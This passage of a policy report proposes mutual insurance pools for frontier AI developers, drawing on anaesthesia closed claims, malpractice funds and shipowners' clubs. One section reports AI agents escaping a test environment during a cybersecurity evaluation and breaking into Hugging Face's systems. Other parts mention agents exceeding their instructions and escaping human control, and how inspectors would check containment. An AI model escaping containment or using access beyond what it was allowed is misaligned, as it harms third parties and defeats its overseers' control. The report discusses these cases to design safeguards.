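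A closed claim is one the insurer has finished handling. The file usually contains the hospital and anaesthesia records, statements from the staff, experts' opinions and the amount paid. Serious anaesthetic injuries are so rare that one hospital might wait years to see a second case of the same kind, but insurers had files from hundreds of hospitals. Practising anaesthetists volunteered to visit the insurers and summarise each file on a standard form. A second anaesthetist then checked their judgement of what had gone wrong. The project removed the names of doctors, patients, hospitals and insurers. By 1999 it had more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurers that together covered about 14,500 of the country's 23,000 anaesthetists.

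Among the first 900 claims, the reviewers found 14 healthy people whose hearts had suddenly stopped during spinal anaesthesia. The staff had responded appropriately by the standards of the time, yet six patients died and the other eight had permanent brain damage. The reviewers suspected that spinal anaesthesia had kept chest compressions from pushing enough blood to the brain. They advised doctors to give adrenaline early, when the pulse and blood pressure first dropped sharply. A single insurer looking only at its own few cases would probably have missed the pattern.

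More importantly, the project found that many patients had died or suffered brain damage from lack of oxygen. Sometimes the anaesthetist had not noticed that a patient was breathing too little, or had put the breathing tube into the gullet instead of the windpipe. Two new devices could reveal these mistakes within minutes. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and measures oxygen in the blood, while a capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath, which shows whether air is reaching the lungs.

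Harvard's hospitals adopted monitoring standards in 1985, before the project had published its main findings. The hospitals jointly owned the insurer that covered them, a group captive, and its claims had drawn attention to anaesthesia. The standards required an anaesthetist to stay in the room and continuously monitor the patient's breathing and circulation. John Eichhorn, who helped write them, later counted ten serious accidents among about 757,000 relatively healthy patients before the standards and one among 244,000 afterwards. At the old rate, the second group would have had about three accidents. Even with no change in the underlying rate, there was about a one-in-six chance of seeing one accident or none, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

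According to OpenAnesthesia, the national society recommended both devices for all anaesthetics in 1986, added oximetry to its standards in 1989 and added carbon dioxide monitoring shortly afterwards. Cheney does not claim that the project caused these standards, but the project's claims were the only substantial national evidence available when the society's committee wrote them.

Insurers then began to give discounts to anaesthetists who followed the standards. Turpin (1990), in *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*, lists discounts of 20 percent from a mutual in Alabama and 25 percent from a doctor-owned insurer in Kansas. Louisiana's medical mutual made oximeters compulsory and gave a 20 percent discount in return.

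### What happened to claims, premiums and deaths

The most detailed figures come from Massachusetts, where a state-controlled insurance association made an agreement with anaesthetists in 1987. At first their premium was five times the rate for the lowest-risk doctors. By 1990 anaesthetists who followed the standards were charged three times that rate, before a 20 percent discount. Their yearly premium fell from $24,268 to $17,219, or about $13,800 after the discount, even though the lowest-risk rate rose.

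Since 1975 the association had received six to eight claims a year for injuries from lack of oxygen. From January 1988 to February 1990 it received two, and blamed one on faulty equipment. That drop is too large to be luck, but it came surprisingly soon for an effect of the agreement. Patients often take a year or more to make a claim, so many of the claims arriving in 1988 should have concerned operations before the agreement. Some doctors were probably using the new monitors by then.

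Nationally, deaths and brain damage fell from 56 percent of anaesthesia claims in the 1970s to 31 percent in the early 1990s. Cheney warns that this could mean either that severe claims became rarer or that minor ones became more common. Starting from 56 severe claims and 44 minor ones, the severe share would fall to 31 percent if severe claims dropped to 20 or if minor ones rose to 125, while the other number stayed the same. Because premiums fell significantly after the mid-1980s, Cheney thinks severe injuries probably did become less common. The improvement in claims did not continue indefinitely. The Doctors Company's *Anesthesiology Closed Claims Study* found that anaesthetists faced claims about as often in 2013 as in 2005.

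Estimates of how often anaesthesia causes death vary widely. The Institute of Medicine's 1999 report *To Err Is Human* described a fall from one death per 5,000 anaesthetics in the early 1980s to about one per 200,000 to 300,000 by the late 1990s. In 2002 the anaesthetist Robert Lagasse reviewed the evidence and put the rate at that time at about one per 13,000, which would mean a far smaller improvement. The estimates depend heavily on which deaths researchers attribute to the anaesthetic, since many of the patients were already very ill.

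### Insurers, machines and the profession

Trout and colleagues credit the Closed Claims Project with helping to cut deaths sharply, and recommend it as a model for AI insurers. Insurers did contribute by opening their files, and pricing anaesthetists as a group gave the whole specialty a reason to reduce injuries. Their discounts for following the standards were also large enough to matter, saving an anaesthetist in Massachusetts about $3,400 a year in 1990.

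But the anaesthetists did the analysis, and their society paid for all of it. Commercial insurers cooperated as well as doctor-owned ones. *Closed Claims Project Subject of ASA Panel* (Caplan, 1992) lists a risk manager from St. Paul, a large commercial insurer, among the speakers at a meeting on the project's impact. Massachusetts's association was not a mutual either. A Colorado insurer that only recommended its safety guidelines, without offering discounts, also reported fewer claims, so discounts may not have been necessary.

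The pattern of claims suggests that the monitors helped prevent injuries. As they spread, claims fell for the two problems they could detect, inadequate breathing and tubes placed in the gullet. Claims over difficult intubations, where the anaesthetist struggles to place the tube at all, stayed roughly constant. Better training or more careful doctors would probably have reduced all three kinds of claim.

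A trial published in 1993 randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients, most of them Danish, to have an oximeter or not. Anaesthetists with oximeters detected low oxygen far more often, but the two groups had similar rates of complications and death. The trial was too small to show whether oximeters reduce deaths caused by anaesthesia. Even at a rate of two per 10,000, each group would have had only about two such deaths.

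The improvement in anaesthesia safety is therefore good evidence for sharing claims files, but much weaker evidence that mutual ownership makes members safer. It also depended on the invention of machines that could detect the main cause of death, and AI developers have no equally reliable way to spot a dangerous model.

### Insurers that charged too little

A malpractice insurer sets its premiums years before it knows what the claims will cost. A claim for a baby injured at birth this year may not be filed for several years, and may take years more to resolve. A new insurer therefore collects plenty of money and pays out little at first. Its members may conclude that it is overcharging them, and in a mutual they can vote for lower premiums.

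Florida's Patient Compensation Fund shows how badly this can end. The state created it in the 1970s, but doctors and hospitals financed it and had to make up any shortfall, much as members of a mutual do when it calls for extra money. Their ordinary insurance covered the first $100,000 of a claim, and the fund promised to pay the rest, without limit. Posner reports that such funds at first charged only 10 to 20 percent of the ordinary premium. A doctor who paid $10,000 for the first $100,000 of cover would have paid $1,000 to $2,000 for the rest. In some years the funds charged nothing, because doctors objected to reserves building up before large claims arrived.

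By the early 1980s claims were arriving, and several funds raised their charges to 25 percent of the ordinary premium, then 50 percent, and in some cases more than 100 percent. Florida capped what its fund would pay at $10 million per claim, but the fund still collapsed. It then had to sue its own doctors and hospitals for more than $100 million in calls that they refused to pay. Developers that relied on calls instead of reserves would be taking the same risk. In the example, after a $10 billion accident with no reserves, the victims would be waiting for $1.6 billion from each of four companies that had done nothing wrong and could contest the calls in court.

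Doctor-owned insurers also got into trouble two decades later. In 1998 they had $126 of claims and other costs for every $100 of premium, according to industry figures, but still made a profit of $17 because they earned $43 by investing the premiums while claims were pending. In 2001 costs reached $141 and investments earned only $31, so they lost $10. The Missouri Department of Insurance's *Medical malpractice in Missouri* (2003) describes a decade of price-cutting, after which several large insurers left the market or became insolvent. Doctors used to cheap cover then suffered "rate shock" when they turned to the insurers that remained.

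Mutual ownership gives some protection against this, because members have no outside shareholders demanding growth. But it also lets customers set the price. An independent actuary, or a regulator who can require adequate reserves, would make it harder for members to set their own premiums too low.

### Thousands of members or five

At the rate Rolph found, the New Jersey exchange's 8,000 doctors would produce about 400 paid claims a year. The five developers in the example would together cause one $10 billion loss every twenty years on average, so 400 such losses would take them 8,000 years. A developers' mutual could not wait for enough claims to judge whether its premiums were high enough.

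It could study smaller failures instead, which should be plentiful when a model has millions of users. But it would be difficult to hide which developer a report came from. An anaesthetist's case can go unrecognised among 4,000 others, whereas engineers at rival companies might recognise a model from the date of an incident or the way it failed. Developers might then withhold the reports that would be most useful to the others.

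Expelling a member would be harder still. If A is three times as likely as the others to have an accident, expelling A would cut each remaining member's average share of losses from $112 million to $80 million a year. But each of the four remaining members would then owe $2 billion after a peer's accident instead of $1.6 billion. A could also keep developing the same models, no longer checked by the mutual's inspectors.

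A doctor dropped by an insurer may keep practising too, but a hospital can stop the doctor operating there and a state board can take away the doctor's licence. Doctors who vote on a colleague also seldom have much to gain from the decision. In a pool of five developers, the four voting on A would all be its direct competitors, so A would have good reason to suspect their motives, and they could reasonably expect A to vote on them one day.

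Insurance for businesses that use AI is a closer match for the Closed Claims Project, because it could have thousands of policyholders and a steady flow of modest claims. Those claims would often involve the frontier developers' models. If the insurers shared their claim files, a developers' mutual could learn from failures its members had never reported to it.

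## Drawing up a pool for a handful of AI developers

The mutual that Trout, Kvist and Dattani proposed in September 2026 would insure its member developers, enforce safety standards, investigate accidents and pay for research into preventing them. Older fields split these jobs between several organisations. Nuclear operators buy insurance from one body and have another inspect their plants, and the anaesthetists' professional society, not an insurer, analysed the closed claims.

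### The 2026 proposal

Trout, Kvist and Dattani begin by arguing that ordinary liability law will not control AI risk, because courts are slow and poorly equipped to deal with AI, and most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers. A settlement can close a case without anyone finding out why the model failed. In a mutual, experts from the other developers would review the incident, and those developers would have money at stake in preventing the next one.

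The same reasoning applies to pooled research. Suppose A discovers a technique that would cut any developer's yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points. If A is uninsured, it saves $10 million a year by using the technique and nothing by giving it to rivals. In the pool with a $2 billion retention, A pays $1.6 billion towards each rival's accident, so giving the technique to the other four saves A $6.4 million a year. This gives A a reason to share the technique, but a weak one if the technique also makes A's models more useful to customers.

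The plan for paying claims comes mainly from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues. It describes the mutual as a non-profit group captive through which frontier developers would insure each other against catastrophes. Commercial insurers and reinsurers would contribute expertise, but the report does not expect them to supply most of the money. Private insurers would pay the first part of a loss and the government the last, and the mutual could add money in between. The report does not say how large each layer should be. Its authors include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, but it states that authorship does not imply their employers' endorsement.

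According to VentureBeat's *Former Anthropic exec raises $15M to insure AI agents*, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs Trout, Kvist and Dattani, sells insurance, safety standards and audits for AI agents, and its investors include a co-founder of Anthropic. A mutual would also need standards and audits. The fullest account of the design is Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, from December 2025. Trout finished that research before joining the company, which did not pay for it, according to a note in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026).

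### Other ways to draw the pool

*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes separate pools for finance, healthcare and human resources, modelled on the shipowners' clubs. Each pool would include both companies that sell AI systems and companies that use them. Membership would be compulsory above a threshold, such as using AI for more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. Members would pay under a published formula based on how widely they use AI and how well they control it. Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools together would share the part between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would pay the rest.

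These pools would have many members and a steady flow of claims, so they could learn from experience as the doctors' insurers did. But sharing between sectors would not protect them against a defect in a widely used model. Suppose a flaw in A's model causes $500 million of claims in each of the three pools. Each pool pays its own first $50 million plus a third of the combined remaining $1.35 billion, for a total of $500 million, which is what it would have paid alone.

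Stetler also places the industry's pool between compulsory private insurance and federally backed reinsurance, so the pool would not cover the worst losses. Developers would have to adopt safety practices to join the scheme, which Stetler presents as an alternative to licensing models.

*AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an alternative without insurance, in which the industry would write binding safety rules under government oversight, as parts of the financial industry do. These rules could bind a developer that would never volunteer to join a mutual, but other developers would not have to pay anything when one broke the rules and caused an accident.

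| Design | Members | Losses the pool pays | Who pays above the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout and colleagues | A few frontier developers | Catastrophes | Possibly bond investors, then the government |
| Stetler | AI developers | Recurring losses short of catastrophe | Federally backed reinsurance |
| Afroze | Sellers and users of AI in one sector | Claims up to $500 million, partly shared with other sectors | Reinsurers |

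### Members and losses

Trout would confine the pool to the few developers at the frontier. They understand the technology, and each would have a large stake in the others' losses. A developer worth only $3 billion is a difficult case because it would bring the pool a large risk and little money, but its peers' supervision might do the most good there.

Trout proposes that the pool cover only catastrophes, partly because the market already disciplines developers for smaller failures. Customers who get bad answers from a model can switch to another, but an attack on a power grid harms people who were never customers and so can't respond that way.

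*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) favours the reverse arrangement for industries whose members face similar AI risks. They would pool their routine losses and buy reinsurance for the large ones. That may suit a group of hospitals, but frontier developers can pay their routine losses themselves and cannot find enough reinsurance for the large ones.

The main advantage of covering small losses is the information they provide. A mutual could get much of that information without paying small claims by requiring members to report every incident above a low threshold. It would then be able to study hundreds of incidents while paying claims on only a few.

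The $10 billion loss in the running example is within the range of real software accidents. Afroze cites an estimate that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused $10 billion in damage worldwide in July 2024. AI did not cause the failure, and the damage a company causes may differ from what it legally owes. But the case shows how quickly one defect can affect many customers.

### What counts as an insured event

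A policy has to say which disasters it covers. Trout would have it name those that insurers usually exclude, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, and systemic harm from large numbers of AI agents. If the policy only mentioned "serious AI accidents", members could spend years arguing over whether a disaster qualified.

The rules also have to define what counts as one event. Suppose a flaw in A's model costs 10,000 businesses $1 million each. If that is one event, A pays its $2 billion retention and the pool pays $8 billion. If it is 10,000 events, each falls below the retention, so A pays the whole $10 billion. Insurers deal with this through aggregation clauses, which define the common factor, such as a shared defect or a single attack, that makes several losses one event. Trout and colleagues recommend specifying that factor in AI policies.

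Applying the retention is harder when a loss involves several developers' models. The July 2026 report warns that interactions among many agents can cause failures that no single agent would have caused alone. If developer A's purchasing agents and developer B's trading agents cause a market crash by reacting to each other, the rules must specify whether A and B each pay a full retention or divide one between them.

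Under the simplest rule, the pool pays whatever a court orders a member to pay, or a reasonable settlement. But if a criminal uses A's model to attack a hospital and a court finds that A was not negligent, the victims get nothing from A or the pool. Trout prefers strict liability, which would make A pay for specified harms even if it had been careful. If A's liability were also exclusive, victims could not sue A's suppliers, so insurers would know which company would face the claim.

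Afroze would let victims claim directly from the pool without proving fault. The pool would pay them, sometimes in amounts set by a fixed schedule, and then recover the money from any member that had been negligent or had broken the pool's rules. This would get money to victims faster and leave the companies to argue about blame. In a pool of five, though, four members would be in a dispute over billions of dollars with a competitor whose internal records they could use as evidence.

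### Retention and limit

A retention works only if the member can pay it. In the example, a developer worth $3 billion would owe $3.6 billion after a $10 billion accident, which it could not pay. The pool could instead set each retention at, say, 5 percent of the money a member has on hand. The table compares a company that has $131 billion, as Anthropic does, with one that has $3 billion.

| Money on hand | Retention | Total paid by the developer at fault | Paid by each peer |
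|---|---|---|---|
| $131 billion | $6.6 billion | $7.2 billion | $0.7 billion |
| $3 billion | $0.15 billion | $2.1 billion | $2 billion |

Under this rule, peers have the most reason to watch the member with the least money of its own to lose. The richer company may object that it pays over three times as much for the same accident. It would also be tempted to move money into subsidiaries, so the rule would have to count the whole corporate group's money. Members would have to promise not to insure their retentions elsewhere.

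The limit is the most the pool will pay for one event. Trout suggests requiring cover of about $2 billion or more, whereas the pool in the running example pays up to $8 billion. Suppose the limit were $2 billion and the retention stayed at $2 billion for everyone. If A had a $10 billion accident, it would pay the first $2 billion, the five members would split the next $2 billion, and A would owe the last $6 billion. A would pay $8.4 billion in total and each peer $400 million. Preventing a one-point rise in A's yearly risk would be worth $4 million a year to B, down from $16 million.

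So the lower limit keeps a rich developer careful but gives its peers little reason to inspect it. The lower limit is probably still safer for companies that can pay the last $6 billion, because they know their own practices best. If a company cannot pay, the victims would bear most of that $6 billion.

### Premiums, calls and shared flaws

Nobody knows the chance of an accident, so the founders would have to base their plans on a guess. Suppose they assume 2 percent a year for each developer, twice the earlier figure, and keep the $2 billion retention and the $8 billion limit. The pool would then pay out an average of $800 million a year, or $160 million per member.

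Such premiums would take ten years to raise the $8 billion for one accident, leaving aside interest and running costs. But there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of the five developers will have an accident in that time. Doubling the premiums would fill the fund in five years, but the chance of an accident during those years would still be about 40 percent.

The mutual would therefore depend on calls for its first decade. After three years the fund would hold $2.4 billion, so if A had an accident then, the five members would owe another $1.12 billion each. Calls let members use their money until the mutual needs it, but Florida's doctors showed how readily people refuse to pay. A developers' mutual could require a bank guarantee for each member's maximum call, or copy NEIL's rule on credit ratings and collateral. Trout would accept only insurers with a high financial strength rating,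 which a young mutual probably couldn't earn on its members' promises alone.

Commercial cover would cost much more for each dollar insured. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year, and Trout expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million. At those prices, $300 million of cover costs $18 million to $30 million a year. If the yearly chance of using all of it is 2 percent, claims would average $6 million a year. Members of a mutual avoid paying the difference, but they carry the risk themselves.

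All these calculations assume that the five developers' accidents are independent. The opposite extreme is a single flaw, present in all their models, that has a 2 percent chance of causing five accidents at once.

| | Independent accidents | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any accident in a year | 9.6 percent | 2 percent |
| Chance of two or more in a year | 0.4 percent | 2 percent |
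| Pool's payment when accidents happen | Usually $8 billion | $40 billion |
| Pool's average payment per year | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Cost to each member when accidents happen | Usually $3.6 billion for the one at fault, $1.6 billion for each peer | $10 billion |

With the shared flaw, every member pays its own $2 billion retention and a fifth of the $40 billion. That is $10 billion each, the same as with no pool, so pooling does not spread the loss. The average yearly cost is the same in both cases, so a premium based on averages would not reflect the difference.

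The truth is probably somewhere between the two. Developers hire from each other, read the same research and rely on some of the same software, so a weakness in one company's safeguards may well exist in another's. Using the same tests and safeguards could make shared weaknesses more likely, so the mutual might specify only what a model must withstand and let each developer decide how to meet that requirement.

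Shared flaws make the pool less useful as insurance but its inspectors more valuable. Removing a flaw that affects only A saves an average of $200 million a year, compared with $1 billion for a flaw that affects all five developers, and the inspectors might need to find the shared flaw only once.

### Who inspects, and what they see

Trout suggests that developers occasionally lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators do to INPO. Since these engineers would later return to employers that compete with the other members, the mutual could have them write standards and review old incidents, while its permanent staff examine current models.

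The mutual could also hire outside auditors. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 companies in the United Kingdom alone sell checks of AI systems, but few if any hold the national accreditation. Because the mutual pays for failures, it has a reason to choose its auditors carefully, unless its members prefer not to learn what a strict one might find.

Some tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks rely on classified information, so private inspectors cannot run them. Trout and colleagues suggest that a government might give the insurer a summary score from such tests, without revealing the tests, in return for safety commitments.

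The inspectors would need access to more than the models on sale. Three parts of a developer's work matter most, and all contain commercial secrets.

| What inspectors examine | What they might find | What a competitor could learn | A possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Skipped tests or ignored warning signs | Training methods and release plans | Permanent staff read the records on the developer's premises |
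| Internal use | Agents exceeding their instructions before release | Unreleased abilities and research plans | Inspectors choose samples of the logs and report only the problems |
| Security | Ways for thieves to steal a model or for agents to escape | Weaknesses that an attacker could exploit | Outside testers report only to the developer and the chief inspector |

Competition law would further restrict what the inspectors could pass on to the other members.

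Even yearly inspections would be too rare. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, agents could complete tasks eight times as long by the next yearly inspection. The report recommends repeated technical tests and ongoing data on how a system behaves, instead of the annual questionnaires that insurers often use. It also recommends keeping logs detailed enough to reconstruct an accident. Without them, a mutual could not establish whether a loss came from A's model, a customer's mistake or another developer's agent.

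### Sanctions short of expulsion

Raising a premium may not influence a rich developer. Doubling A's $160 million premium would cost about a tenth of a percent of what Anthropic has on hand. The mutual would also struggle to justify the exact increase, since it has no record of catastrophes on which to base the calculation.

Raising the retention would also protect the other members. If A's retention rose from $2 billion to $6 billion, A would pay $6.8 billion after a $10 billion accident instead of $3.6 billion, and each peer would pay $800 million instead of $1.6 billion. With a 2 percent yearly chance of such an accident, the change would cost A an average of $64 million a year. But it would halve what each peer gained from keeping A safe, so the inspectors would have to keep monitoring A after the retention rose.

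A more precise sanction would be to withhold cover from one model or activity. If A skipped the required tests on a new model, the mutual could keep insuring A's other models but refuse to pay for accidents involving the new one until A ran the tests. Shipowners' clubs do much the same when an owner leaves a defect unrepaired. Trout points out that insurers can impose such conditions even if they cannot calculate a developer's risk, as cyber insurers do when they require extra login checks.

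Afroze would suspend an unsafe member's cover until the member corrected the problem. That puts pressure on the member, but victims may go unpaid if an accident happens in the meantime. The mutual could pay them and then bill A, which would work if A were rich. If A had only $3 billion, its peers would bear most of the loss, so they would want the power to stop the dangerous activity sooner.

Because the other four members compete with A, an independent panel could decide on the sanction after hearing the inspectors' evidence and A's reply. The members would vote only on the general rules.

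### Losses too large for the pool

Trout and colleagues think private markets could barely cover catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars. Suppose, for illustration, that the five developers could raise $300 billion between them and one of them caused $500 billion of harm. Even if the pool set no limit on payouts, $200 billion would go unpaid, because the mutual as a whole would be judgment-proof beyond $300 billion.

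A catastrophe might also leave the members with much less money. According to the July 2026 report, an AI disaster could make investors abandon the industry. The members would then have to pay calls just as their share prices collapsed and nobody would lend to them. The mutual should therefore keep its reserves out of AI companies' shares and be wary of counting on money that members hope to raise later.

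The mutual would not cover some of the harm. Trout and colleagues estimate that the September 11 attacks caused about $150 billion of losses in 2026 dollars, including lost output. Deaths and damaged property made up about $56 billion of the total. They suggest that an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars. If the cost were $3 trillion, a mutual that paid for all the direct damage would cover about 3 percent of it.

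Other sources could pay part of what the pool could not. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The government could promise to pay for losses above a certain amount, but *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* considers this politically unlikely until a large AI loss has forced the government to act. Even then, the promise may be too small or may not cover losses abroad. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that the worst AI harms could exceed the capacity of any single state.

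No payment would matter after some catastrophes. Trout and colleagues accept that nobody can insure against human extinction, but suggest that insuring related risks might still help to control it. For example, poor containment might let an agent damage other companies' computers, or let a much more capable agent escape human control permanently. A mutual that improves containment to avoid claims for damaged computers also reduces the risk of a permanent escape.

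This indirect protection can fail when a precaution is worth much more to the world than to the members. Suppose a precaution would cut the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in 10,000. It would be worth $1 billion a year to the world, but only $30 million to members who could lose at most $300 billion. If it cost them $100 million a year, they would be better off financially without it. Founders who want inspectors to look for such dangers would have to make the precautions a condition of cover, whether or not they save the mutual money.

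The law could also make near misses more expensive. Trout and colleagues describe a proposal by Gabriel Weil, a law professor, to do this with punitive damages. If an incident caused $1 million of damage but had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion, a court could charge the developer for the $100 million of expected harm as well. The inspectors would then have a financial reason to treat a near miss as a serious event, though courts might find it very hard to estimate the odds.

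### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a closed environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, reports that within a few weeks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain agents. Their test environments may have had similar weaknesses, or one disclosure may have prompted the others to look for failures of their own.

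In a mutual, OpenAI would have to report the escape as soon as it discovered what had happened, even if it knew of no damage. Hugging Face might notice first, so outsiders would also need a way to alert the mutual. The inspectors would send the other members a short warning, with enough detail for them to check their own test environments but not enough to help an attacker. A policy that covered only products on sale would not have covered this incident, because it happened during a test.

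The mutual's permanent staff would investigate, using OpenAI's logs and perhaps an outside evaluator. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour in August. The mutual's contract could settle in advance what such investigators may see, so that a developer would not have to negotiate access during a crisis. Engineers from rival companies could review the findings once the investigators had removed commercial secrets.

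The pool would probably pay nothing. If the intrusion cost Hugging Face a hypothetical $50 million, OpenAI would pay all of it within its retention. Under Stetler's scheme, the industry might share the cost as a recurring loss, and with a no-fault rule like Afroze's, Hugging Face could claim without proving that OpenAI had been careless. The Los Angeles Times reported in November that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The mutual's rules would have to specify whether the pool covers penalties in such a case, and they should exclude them, because a penalty shared with four other companies would do less to deter the one at fault.

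The other members would mainly want to prevent a more expensive repeat. The inspectors could require OpenAI to isolate its test environment properly, check the isolation by trying to break out, and hold every member to the same requirement. They could not impose it on the AI Security Institute, which is a government body. If OpenAI refused, the mutual could refuse to cover such tests or raise OpenAI's retention. OpenAI could still carry on at its own expense, unless the law or its customers required it to have the mutual's cover.

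## Getting competing developers to join and stay

Withholding cover lets a mutual discipline a developer only if the developer wants the cover. Doctors need insurance to work in most hospitals, and tankers need it to dock at most major oil terminals. Frontier developers face no comparable pressure to join a pool yet, and in the running example they have little financial reason to join voluntarily.

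### What each developer would gain

A developer that can pay the whole $10 billion and has a 1 percent yearly chance of an accident would expect to pay that amount once in a century if it stayed out of the pool. As a member, it would expect to pay $3.6 billion once and $1.6 billion four times, which also comes to $10 billion. Membership makes its costs steadier but no lower. That helps a company that one accident could ruin, but Anthropic, with about $131 billion on hand, can cover a loss of this size itself.

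A poor developer has even less reason to join. A developer worth $3 billion would lose everything after its own accident whether or not it was a member, but as a member it would also have to help pay for its peers' accidents. Gabriel Weil, writing in AI Frontiers, doubts that the market will produce cover for the largest catastrophes by itself, because developers have little incentive to insure against damages they could never pay.

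| Developer | Average yearly cost outside the pool | Average yearly cost in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, with peers as safe as itself | $100 million | $100 million |
| Worth $3 billion, with peers as safe as itself | $30 million | $94 million |
| Rich and safe, with one peer three times as risky | $100 million | $132 million |
| Rich and three times as risky as its peers | $300 million | $172 million |

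Only the risky developer saves money by joining. If one of the four safe developers leaves, the cost to each of the other three rises from $132 million to $140 million. It rises to $153 million after a second departure, and after a third the last safe member pays $180 million. Charging the risky developer more would prevent these departures, but the mutual would need inspectors to find out which developer is risky, and it won't have any until developers join.

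Friedman points out that many of the largest American law firms insure each other through mutuals, although they compete fiercely and could buy commercial cover. That is encouraging, but a mutual of AI developers might ask members to postpone their most valuable products, which law firms' insurers do not do.

### A year of monitoring against a week of sales

In the running example, B gains $16 million a year if somebody stops A from dropping its safety tests. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July 2026. If the two companies earned equal amounts, each would take in $16 million in less than three hours.

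Inspectors who can delay A's models can also delay B's. B could keep selling its older models while a new one is delayed, but if a one-week delay reduced its sales that week by just 1.7 percent, the lost revenue would equal B's gain from a whole year of monitoring A, though lost revenue is not the same as lost profit.

Developers have accepted delays when they had no choice. In June 2026 American export controls led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes to one of its own before release because the government asked for them, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Both companies called the demands excessive. If a mutual had made the same demands, either company could have resigned from it.

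Developers might accept a delay more readily if it applied to everyone. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A mutual could turn that support into a common rule, but a single large developer outside the pool would make the others nervous about obeying it.

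The contract could also make leaving expensive. Shipowners who leave a club still owe calls for past years, and a developers' mutual could go further by holding a deposit. Suppose inspectors delay B's model for four weeks, at a cost of 5 percent of its sales, or about $190 million. B would hesitate to resign if it had to forfeit a $1 billion deposit. But developers that foresee such a dispute would be reluctant to put down the deposit.

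### The tankers that left the clubs

Shipowners have recently been quick to leave their insurance clubs when the rules became expensive. Since December 2022 the G7 countries and the European Union have let their companies insure shipments of Russian crude oil only if the oil sells at or below a capped price, and the clubs have to comply. In September 2025 the European Union and Britain lowered their cap to $47.60 a barrel. A seller who could otherwise get $60 a barrel would lose $8.7 million by respecting that cap on a cargo of 700,000 barrels, so sellers can pay shipowners generously to ignore it.

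Many owners took the money. In 2024 the International Group of P&I Clubs told a British parliamentary committee that about 800 tankers had left its clubs as a direct result of the cap. The insurer Allianz estimated in its *Safety and Shipping Review 2025* that 17 percent of the world's tankers belonged to the "shadow fleet", which carries sanctioned oil, and that nearly 600 tankers were carrying Russian oil.

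These owners could find insurance elsewhere. Russian companies sold it, and in January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned two of them, Ingosstrakh and AlfaStrakhovanie. In October 2025, Reuters reported that Maritime Mutual, a small New Zealand insurer, had covered tankers carrying tens of billions of dollars' worth of Iranian and Russian oil. The company denied breaching sanctions. Governments also acted against the ships themselves, and by that month the European Union had banned 557 of them from its ports.

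The owners left to escape a rule that governments had imposed for political reasons, so their departure does not show that they would have left over a club's safety standards. Most of the world's shipping also stayed in the clubs. But the clubs' surveyors can no longer inspect the tankers that left, and the coasts those tankers pass still bear the risk of a spill. The owners could leave because some buyers and ports accepted other insurance, whereas a developer that quit a mutual would currently need no insurance to keep its customers.

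### Making cover compulsory

Trout doesn't expect such a mutual to form by default, and proposes a law requiring the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes. The law would bar pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their owner. Otherwise A could put the required $2 billion into one and comply without letting anyone else examine its work. Victims could still count on the $2 billion, but A's rivals would have no stake in preventing the accident.

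Trout would rather have one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, than several competing ones. Some insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, and some have helped policyholders avoid liability through superficial compliance or by hiding information. A single insurer would have no rivals to undercut. But if the law requires cover and only one body sells it, that body can put a developer out of business by refusing to insure it. A's four competitors should not hold that power over A unless A can appeal to someone independent.

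Trout also responds to the objections that nobody can price the risk, that the insurance lobby would gain influence, and that a mandate would crowd out direct regulation. On pricing, Weil argues that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to provide cover, set high where there is little evidence. Insurers covered satellite launches before they had any record of losses. Weil also thinks yearly policies can keep up with the technology if they cover the developer as a whole. A new frontier training run or an unexpected capability would trigger a fresh assessment, but ordinary updates would not.

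The two disagree about which harms to cover. Weil would make insurance compulsory only for harms that private capital can pay for. If a catastrophe would bankrupt an insurer, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, so its premium is a poor guide to the worst risks. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. Members of a mutual also have nothing more to lose once their money runs out, though five rich developers could cover much larger losses than an ordinary insurer before that happened.

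The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors. Weil argues that Congress could add an insurance requirement with one amendment. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress is currently deadlocked on AI and that President Trump opposes new federal legislation.

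### Making rivals liable for one another

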